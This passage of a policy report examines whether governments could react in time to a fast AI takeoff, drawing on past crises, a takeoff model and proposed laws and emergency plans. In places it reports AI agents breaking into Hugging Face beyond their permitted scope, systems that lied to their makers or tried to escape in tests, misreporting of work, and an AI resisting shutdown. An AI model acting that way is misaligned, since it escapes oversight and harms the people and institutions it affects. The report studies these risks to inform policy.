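Most recently, on 3 December, the White House published deadlines for the September accord. By 31 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

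### Europe and international efforts

The European Union has the most extensive binding law on AI. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those companies use to screen job applicants. Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July.

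The high-risk duties mainly concern how organisations use AI, so their postponement matters less for an AI takeoff than it might seem. The Act's separate rules for companies that develop general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, are closer to the danger in the letter. But when Chan and colleagues reviewed the existing reporting rules, including the EU's code of practice and laws in California and New York, they found that the rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies or do not specify what companies must measure.

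Two international initiatives followed in November 2026. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. According to The Next Web, neither the United States nor China signed. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year. Under this report's definitions, the Paris Call is a declaration and Guterres's appeal is a request for action.

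None of these measures is decisive yet. They mostly cover the release of finished models or the collection of information, whereas the acceleration described in the letter would begin inside companies, with models the public has not seen. This standard is arguably too strict, since no measure can change the course of a crisis that has not started. Hiring an auditor is a cheap precaution, like lowering the water behind a suspect dam. Governments began to take such precautions within months of the July incident, but they have not yet taken an expensive one.

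### Proposals for stronger laws

Three bills proposed in Congress would go much further. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally and before release. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of the company's research.

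The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after enactment, but most of its other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress had passed it on 6 December 2026, those provisions would take effect in June 2028. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which, by the middle of 2028, AI can automate research projects that take people months. The extrapolations may well be wrong, but if they are right, the Act's main safeguards would start at about the time they were needed.

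Amodei made similar proposals in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

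### Credible warnings or regulatory capture?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. The concern is reasonable, because a company as large as Anthropic can easily pay for auditors and risk assessments that a start-up could not afford. Smaller companies already have a grievance because the administration has kept its rules for advanced models private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

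However, a warning can be true even if the person giving it would profit, as when an engineer whose firm repairs dams reports a crack. Business interests also don't explain all the evidence. People from fiercely competing companies signed the July letter. OpenAI disclosed an incident that embarrassed it, and Hugging Face had discovered the break-in on its own. Researchers from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated the agents' behaviour.

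The evidence that AI is taking over AI research relies much more on what the companies themselves report. Anthropic, for example, reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Even *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan and colleagues, has co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic, alongside many academics. Requiring companies to report to the government would help to settle whether this is happening.

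A more substantial criticism is that the warnings are speculative. Nobody has observed a runaway acceleration in AI progress. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and note that current systems still disobey instructions, misreport their work and fail at some tasks that experienced researchers can complete. They also warn that badly designed powers could let a government slow down every company except one it favoured. These are good reasons to doubt any particular forecast and to be careful with new powers, but they do not discredit the warnings. A credible warning can describe an unlikely event, and even an unlikely disaster can justify a precaution.

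Other critics think the July letter was too mild. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that it opened with AI's benefits and never mentioned extinction. He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. In reply, thezvi defended the vague wording because it allowed people with very different views to sign. The 2023 statement also gave up detail for broader support. Vague wording can help a warning attract over a thousand signatures, which makes it hard to ignore, but it also tends to give a government less to act on.

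### How ready governments are for an AI emergency

Chan and colleagues conclude that "we are not sufficiently prepared". They recommend that governments write emergency plans for several scenarios, including a loss of control over AI, and rehearse them in war games. They also want governments to work out with data centre operators how to pause particular research workloads. Past crises suggest that not having such plans is a serious weakness.

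Most research on AI safety concerns how to keep control of AI systems. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, found very little research on what to do after losing it. Most of the explicit planning work he cites dates from 2025 or later. It includes studies by the research organisations RAND and Apollo Research, and one by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience on gaps in the UK government's arrangements.

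Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental emergencies from adversarial ones. In an accidental emergency, many AI systems interact too fast for people to supervise, and the trouble stops once they are disconnected from each other. He recommends automatic circuit-breakers, similar to the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. Governments could introduce these now with fairly little political difficulty. In an adversarial emergency, an AI system works against attempts to stop it. The government would need a planned series of increasingly severe steps, from isolating some computers to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, electricity supplies. It would also have to remove the threat before restoring anything, or the problem would start again.

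The severe steps could themselves kill people, so leaders would hesitate to order them. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing food, medicine and power supplies to withstand a shutdown, partly because leaders are more likely to order steps the country can survive. The three past crises also support this reasoning.

His framework is a proposal and does not test how any government would perform. A better measure would resemble the 7-1-7 target for disease outbreaks. It would record the dates when an agent first exceeded its permitted scope, when someone noticed and when the authorities heard about it. The July incident is a discouraging first data point. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

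## Could governments react in time to a fast AI takeoff?

Many people expect governments to step in once AI becomes visibly dangerous. The essay *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes a belief its author once held, that some early disaster would wake politicians up and they would legislate before it was too late. Past emergencies seem to support this, since governments have started wars, rescued banks and closed whole economies within weeks. The argument against it has four steps:

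1. Governments took those measures quickly only if we count from the trigger.
2. They had received credible warnings weeks, months or years earlier, and had mostly waited.
3. During a takeoff, AI would keep improving while a government waited as well as while it reacted.
4. We should therefore compare the total delay, and not just the reaction time, with the length of the takeoff.

The three crises support the first two steps, but they were chosen because they were disasters, so they probably exaggerate how long governments usually wait. Whether the delay would be too long depends on how quickly a takeoff unfolds.

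### How long the build-up might take

Chan and colleagues' estimate of a tenfold pace within about a year and a half of full automation comes from a simple model. It describes AI progress by the quality of AI software, *A*, and the size of the research workforce, *E*:

**dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ**

The left side is how fast software improves. On the right, λ measures how much progress extra researchers add, and β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Once AI does all the research, better software amounts to more or better researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ is larger than β. The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ divided by β, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

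Chan and colleagues average estimates from three subfields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality makes progress 31% faster, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent gains in the efficiency of training. Progress would then reach ten times its original pace after about 8.5 doublings, or roughly 17 months.

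Solving the same equation for time gives the pace at every point on the way, where *t* is the number of months since full automation:

**speed-up factor = 1 / (1 − t/19)**

The pace doubles after about 9½ months and reaches five times the original after about 15 months and ten times after about 17. Most of that period would therefore feel like a moderate acceleration, with the steepest part at the end. At 19 months the formula gives an infinite pace, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues point out that such models break down at the extremes, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and computer speed is limited.

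The estimate is uncertain even before that point. For two of the three subfields, the 90% range for *r* includes values below 1, which would mean progress slows down instead of speeding up. The data also come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the gains credited to researchers may be due to hardware, which would make the true *r* lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its initial training, and counting those would make *r* higher.

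The calculation also ignores shortages of computing power and data. The limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not cause such an acceleration if experiments need ever more computing power as the largest training runs grow. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments do need more. Internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress after 2028, although AI systems can learn from their own attempts in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Seventeen months is one plausible case, but a build-up could take much longer or never happen.

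### How much progress fits into a delay

While a government delays, AI progress continues at the accelerated pace:

**progress during a delay = delay × speed-up factor**

The table applies this to three delays from the past crises, with the result in years of progress at today's pace.

| Delay | Measured from and to | At twice today's pace | At ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | Lehman's failure to the bank rescue law | 0.1 years | 0.5 years |
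| 45 days | September 11 attacks to the Patriot Act | 0.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 83 days | First COVID-19 reports to the UK lockdown | 0.5 years | 2.3 years |

Chan and colleagues cite measurements in which the length of tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that trend represents today's pace, half a year of progress makes the tasks four times longer, and 2.3 years of progress makes them more than 500 times longer. This is only an illustration, because the trend also reflects growth in computing power, but it shows why 83 days could be a long time. A government that started drafting a rule for one generation of AI might finish it after several more had arrived.

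Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly imagines the last century's ideas and inventions compressed into a decade. At that pace, American and Soviet leaders would have had 31 hours, rather than 13 days, to avoid a nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

If the warning came at the start of the 17-month build-up, the UK's total delay of 83 days would take up about a sixth of it, and the 255 days from Clarke's January 2001 memo to the first strikes on Afghanistan would take up about half. The bank rescue came just over four years after the FBI's warning about mortgage fraud and 25 months after Roubini's later warning. A government that took either length of time to act on AI would still not have acted when the pace reached ten times today's.

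Some definitions of a fast takeoff allow no time for any of these delays. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes Bostrom, who described a takeoff lasting "minutes, hours, or days", and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2008 described one lasting weeks or less. California's order, the fastest decisive action in the three crises, came eight days after the trigger.

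Luuk doubts that AI could transform the physical world that quickly, because experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. In his simulations, an agent made discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time, and a physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one. Even an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. This gap follows largely from the assumed testing times, which are reasonable for fields such as medicine and manufacturing. The assumption applies much less to AI research, which is mostly digital, as Luuk accepts. AI research could therefore accelerate quickly even if its effects on factories and laboratories took longer.

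Governments could also try to act faster. Chan and colleagues suggest using AI in policy work, which might shorten the time officials need to analyse evidence or draft rules. It would do less to speed up steps that require people to agree, such as getting a majority in Congress, which was the slowest step of the 2008 financial rescue.

### COVID-19 as a test for a slow takeoff

People have disputed whether governments would cope even with a slow AI takeoff since the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. A slow takeoff should give governments time to learn from earlier, weaker AI, act on warning signs, and agree that the problem is serious. Victoria Krakovna's *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) argued that COVID-19 had offered all three opportunities and that most institutions had wasted them. They had experience of SARS but did not adapt its lessons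 to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month to stock up on protective equipment and expand testing, and most did neither. In March, people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu".

Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, thought this was a bad sign for AI, where the danger is less tangible than a disease. She wrote that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved.

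Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in his Alignment Newsletter. He expected fewer new problems with AI than with COVID-19, and more time to make decisions. He also thought people could prevent dangerous AI systems from being built at all, whereas nobody can rule out new diseases. In a longer comment, he observed that most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for the virus, but he considered it more than fast enough for a slow takeoff lasting years.

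Shah and Krakovna disagree less about how governments behaved than about how much time AI would allow. Shah's figure of two months fits the measured delays well. A two-month delay would hardly matter at today's pace of AI progress, but at ten times that pace, AI would advance as much in those two months as it now does in about 1.7 years. His argument therefore works for the takeoff he had in mind but weakens as the takeoff gets faster. He also started counting in mid-January, while Krakovna included the earlier years when experts had warned that a coronavirus outbreak was likely and governments had not filled their stockpiles. Shah himself expected that AI might never produce the kind of crisis that makes institutions hurry, which is a serious concession.

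In a later review of her own post, Krakovna was more hopeful. She thought that governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, so they could improve with practice, at least on warnings that resembled earlier ones. Even so, the UK delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to cancel Christmas, and Canada and the UK banned travel over Omicron when it was already spreading at home. If she is right that practice helps, small AI incidents are useful, and a takeoff that produced none would be more dangerous.

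### Would a smaller AI disaster change policy?

People who worry about AI use the term "warning shot" for such an incident, which does limited harm but reveals a much greater danger. In *Will there be warning shots?*, published in 2025 on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares advise governments not to wait for one. They recall that people used to argue the world would take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in tests, and most people paid little attention. Each case looked minor or artificial, and later ones were no longer news.

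Yudkowsky and Soares also expect any clear disaster to come from a fairly weak AI, because a superintelligent one would not leave people a chance to respond. The public might then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could argue that they had to move faster to build better defences.

Their main historical evidence is what happened to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. They argue that the possibility alone should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, yet most of the research continued. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, had already called this a much easier test than AI, because only a few researchers wanted the experiments and governments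 often paid for them, whereas AI has enormous commercial interests behind it.

Several readers replied that one failure proves little, since governments have banned CFCs and chemical weapons and have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. The best answer came from another reader, who recalled research suggesting that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Companies had good substitutes for CFCs, but neither they nor armies have a substitute for advanced AI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* argued that the reaction to a warning shot would depend on things Soares had neglected, including how suddenly the harm appeared, whether a response was ready, and who was advising the government.

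The gain-of-function example is also better evidence about reform than about emergencies. Governments that failed to restrict the research had closed schools and borders within weeks, because the virus was still spreading and people could see the harm. Its possible origin in a laboratory was disputed, and banning experiments would not have saved anyone already ill. In an AI emergency, governments would probably act quickly against a system that was still doing damage, and much more slowly against the research that had produced it.

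The post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster* takes the opposite view to Soares. One reader found it persuasive because it distinguished man-made accidents from natural disasters, which the usual comparison with COVID-19 does not. Governments should find it easier to act on an accident with an obvious culprit. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger objected that the title was too confident, which seems fair because nobody can know in advance whether the culprit will be obvious.

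Yudkowsky and Soares think warning shots can be of some use. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them the opportunity. A minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough officials already wanted one. But the Iraq example also shows that a crisis can speed up a bad plan as easily as a good one.

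### Crises as openings for international agreement

Even a government that reacted in time might hesitate to restrain its own companies while a rival country's companies continued. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) consider binding international agreement on AI close to impossible at present, mainly because the United States and China both put national advantage first. They think a crisis could briefly change this by making inaction worse than cooperation.

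A comparison of past crises suggests what helps governments react in time. In the 2008 financial crisis, all the major economies suffered at once, experts largely agreed on how the panic was spreading, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. COVID-19 did at least as much harm, but governments argued about its origin, competed for vaccines and relied on a World Health Organization that could not enforce anything.

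Wilkinson and colleagues also examine WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computer files for ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost the UK's health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. An independent researcher, not a government, stopped the program that same evening by registering a web address, which is sobering for anyone hoping that governments will stop a fast-moving digital threat. Britain then reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but the episode led to little international governance.

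By these standards, a takeoff looks more like COVID-19 than the 2008 financial crisis. The country with the leading AI companies could expect to gain from a takeoff, at least at first, and experts already disagree about how AI systems would behave. A failure that hit everyone equally, such as AI agents disrupting banks around the world, would make agreement easier.

Governments may also act too slowly. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law to reform banking after the financial crisis, became law on 21 July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed. That is longer than the entire build-up in Chan and colleagues' estimate. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend drafting treaties in advance. For the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a family of refrigerant gases, American officials had a full draft ready years before other countries were willing to sign. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend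 that governments decide beforehand which events would activate emergency powers, and prepare technical means of shutting models down. These proposals fit the evidence from past crises, in which governments used whatever plans they already had. But having a treaty ready shortens only the reaction time, and countries still need a reason to sign it.

### Is the waiting already over?

The strongest reply to the four-step argument is that its total includes delay from before the takeoff. Scientists and company leaders warned governments about extinction from AI in May 2023, and more specific warnings have followed. If a takeoff began in 2027, years of the total delay would already have passed while AI was improving at an ordinary pace. Only the reaction time might remain. In the three crises, decisive action came 8 to 26 days after the trigger, although some later measures, such as the Patriot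 Act, took longer.

This reply is correct about the arithmetic. Time that passes before a takeoff begins uses up none of the takeoff, so the total delay from the earliest warning is the wrong figure to compare with its length. If the trigger comes after the takeoff has begun, the right figure is:

**time lost during the takeoff = time from its start to the trigger + reaction time**

The time lost could still be long, because the trigger might come late. The next table shows how fast AI would be progressing by the time a government acted, based on the formula for the speed-up factor. The 26-day delay is the time from the September 11 attacks to the first strikes on Afghanistan, and the 83-day delay represents a slow reaction.

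| Pace when the trigger comes | Pace after 26 days | Pace after 83 days |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 1.0 times | 1.2 times |
| Twice today's pace | 2.2 times | 2.8 times |
| Five times today's pace | 6.5 times | 17.7 times |

A government that reacts slowly loses little if the trigger comes early. It is better placed reacting slowly to a trigger that comes when AI progress is at twice today's pace than reacting quickly to one that comes at five times today's pace. Most of what can go wrong therefore depends on when the trigger comes. The exact figures rest on one uncertain model, but the pattern holds for any process that keeps accelerating.

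Governments acted in 2001 and 2008 because something had happened, not because they had waited long enough, so the time already spent waiting does not bring a trigger closer. If nothing comparable happens with AI, governments could keep waiting to act on the 2023 warning.

The years since 2023 can still help if governments use them to prepare, just as the US Treasury sketched a bank rescue before Lehman failed. But American measures on AI so far do little about companies using unreleased models for internal research, which is where a takeoff would start.

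### A visible, early and survivable trigger

Reaction time would matter only if a takeoff produced an event that outsiders could see, that happened while progress was still fairly slow, and that left the government able to respond. The past crises easily met the last condition because the governments that had to respond remained in office and in control.

Governments could struggle to see a takeoff starting because companies use their newest models internally first. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, also on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, points out that large data centres are easy to find because satellites can see them and their power supplies. But satellite images don't show whether the computers are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. For that, governments depend mostly on what companies choose to report. Anthropic, for instance,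 has reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Officials who checked this figure twice a year could have missed the entire rise as it happened.

An early signal would also be ambiguous. In the model, the pace takes half of the 19 months to double, and a doubling may be hard to recognise when a single training run can take three months and results vary from one model to the next. Krakovna expected people to keep dismissing each advance as not real AI. By the time everyone recognised the acceleration, little of the 19 months might be left.

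Whether a delay is survivable depends on what AI systems could do by the time governments act. Chan and colleagues note that AI may speed up threats more than defences. It could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. They also describe a more reassuring possibility, in which AI becomes superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics or cyberattacks, long before it does in general. Society would then have more time, and probably some alarming but limited incidents to learn from.

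The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was such an incident, but it led mostly to voluntary measures. Officials could take it seriously without concluding that a takeoff was near. A trigger early enough to be useful may generally be too weak to convince the people who have to act.

A threshold agreed in advance, like those in the 7-1-7 rules for outbreaks, could partly replace a trigger. If a government had decided that, say, a doubling in the pace of AI progress would bring emergency rules into force, it would not need a shock to act.

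### Safeguards that work while governments decide

A slow response is dangerous only if no safeguards limit the risk in the meantime. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) compare the time between important changes to AI systems with the time people need to assess and respond to each one. They argue that even if the response takes longer, the gap between what AI can do and what people can control need not widen, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the company can postpone using the system until a response is ready.

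Suppose a rule barred companies from using a much stronger model for AI research until outside experts had tested it. If the tests took 83 days, the company would have to wait that long. Without the rule, the company would keep using the model during those 83 days, and the public would be less safe while the government tried to catch up.

Such waiting periods could lengthen a takeoff considerably. Suppose each doubling of software quality counted as a much stronger model, and research stopped during the 60 to 90 days that Dario Amodei has suggested companies wait. Nine waits would then add 18 to 27 months to the 17-month build-up. Researchers would probably make some progress in the meantime, so the real effect would be smaller. In Luuk's simulations, slow outside authorisation for some steps in the digital setting also reduced a superintelligent agent's speed advantage over an ordinary one,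 from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because the authorisation took equally long for both.

Other safeguards reduce the harm without slowing AI down. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, use the term adaptation for reducing the expected damage from a given AI capability once it has spread. They recommend it partly because controlling who develops AI becomes harder as the number of developers grows. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* goes further and treats such resilience as a reason to be wary of restrictions, which limit companies that have harmed nobody and delay beneficial uses. This is a good argument against restricting every new model, but it is weaker against a rule limited to the few companies that could start a takeoff, because many forms of resilience, such as vaccine factories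 and new legal institutions, take years to build and could not keep up once progress accelerated.

Safeguards also have to work on systems that do not exist yet. A test designed for one generation of AI may miss what the next one can do, and companies have strong reasons to stay just outside any rule that slows them down, as mortgage lenders did after the Federal Reserve changed its rules in 2001. An AI company could similarly split one large improvement into several small ones, so that none counted as a much stronger model. An inspector working inside the company would have a better chance of noticing this than an official who reads its reports.
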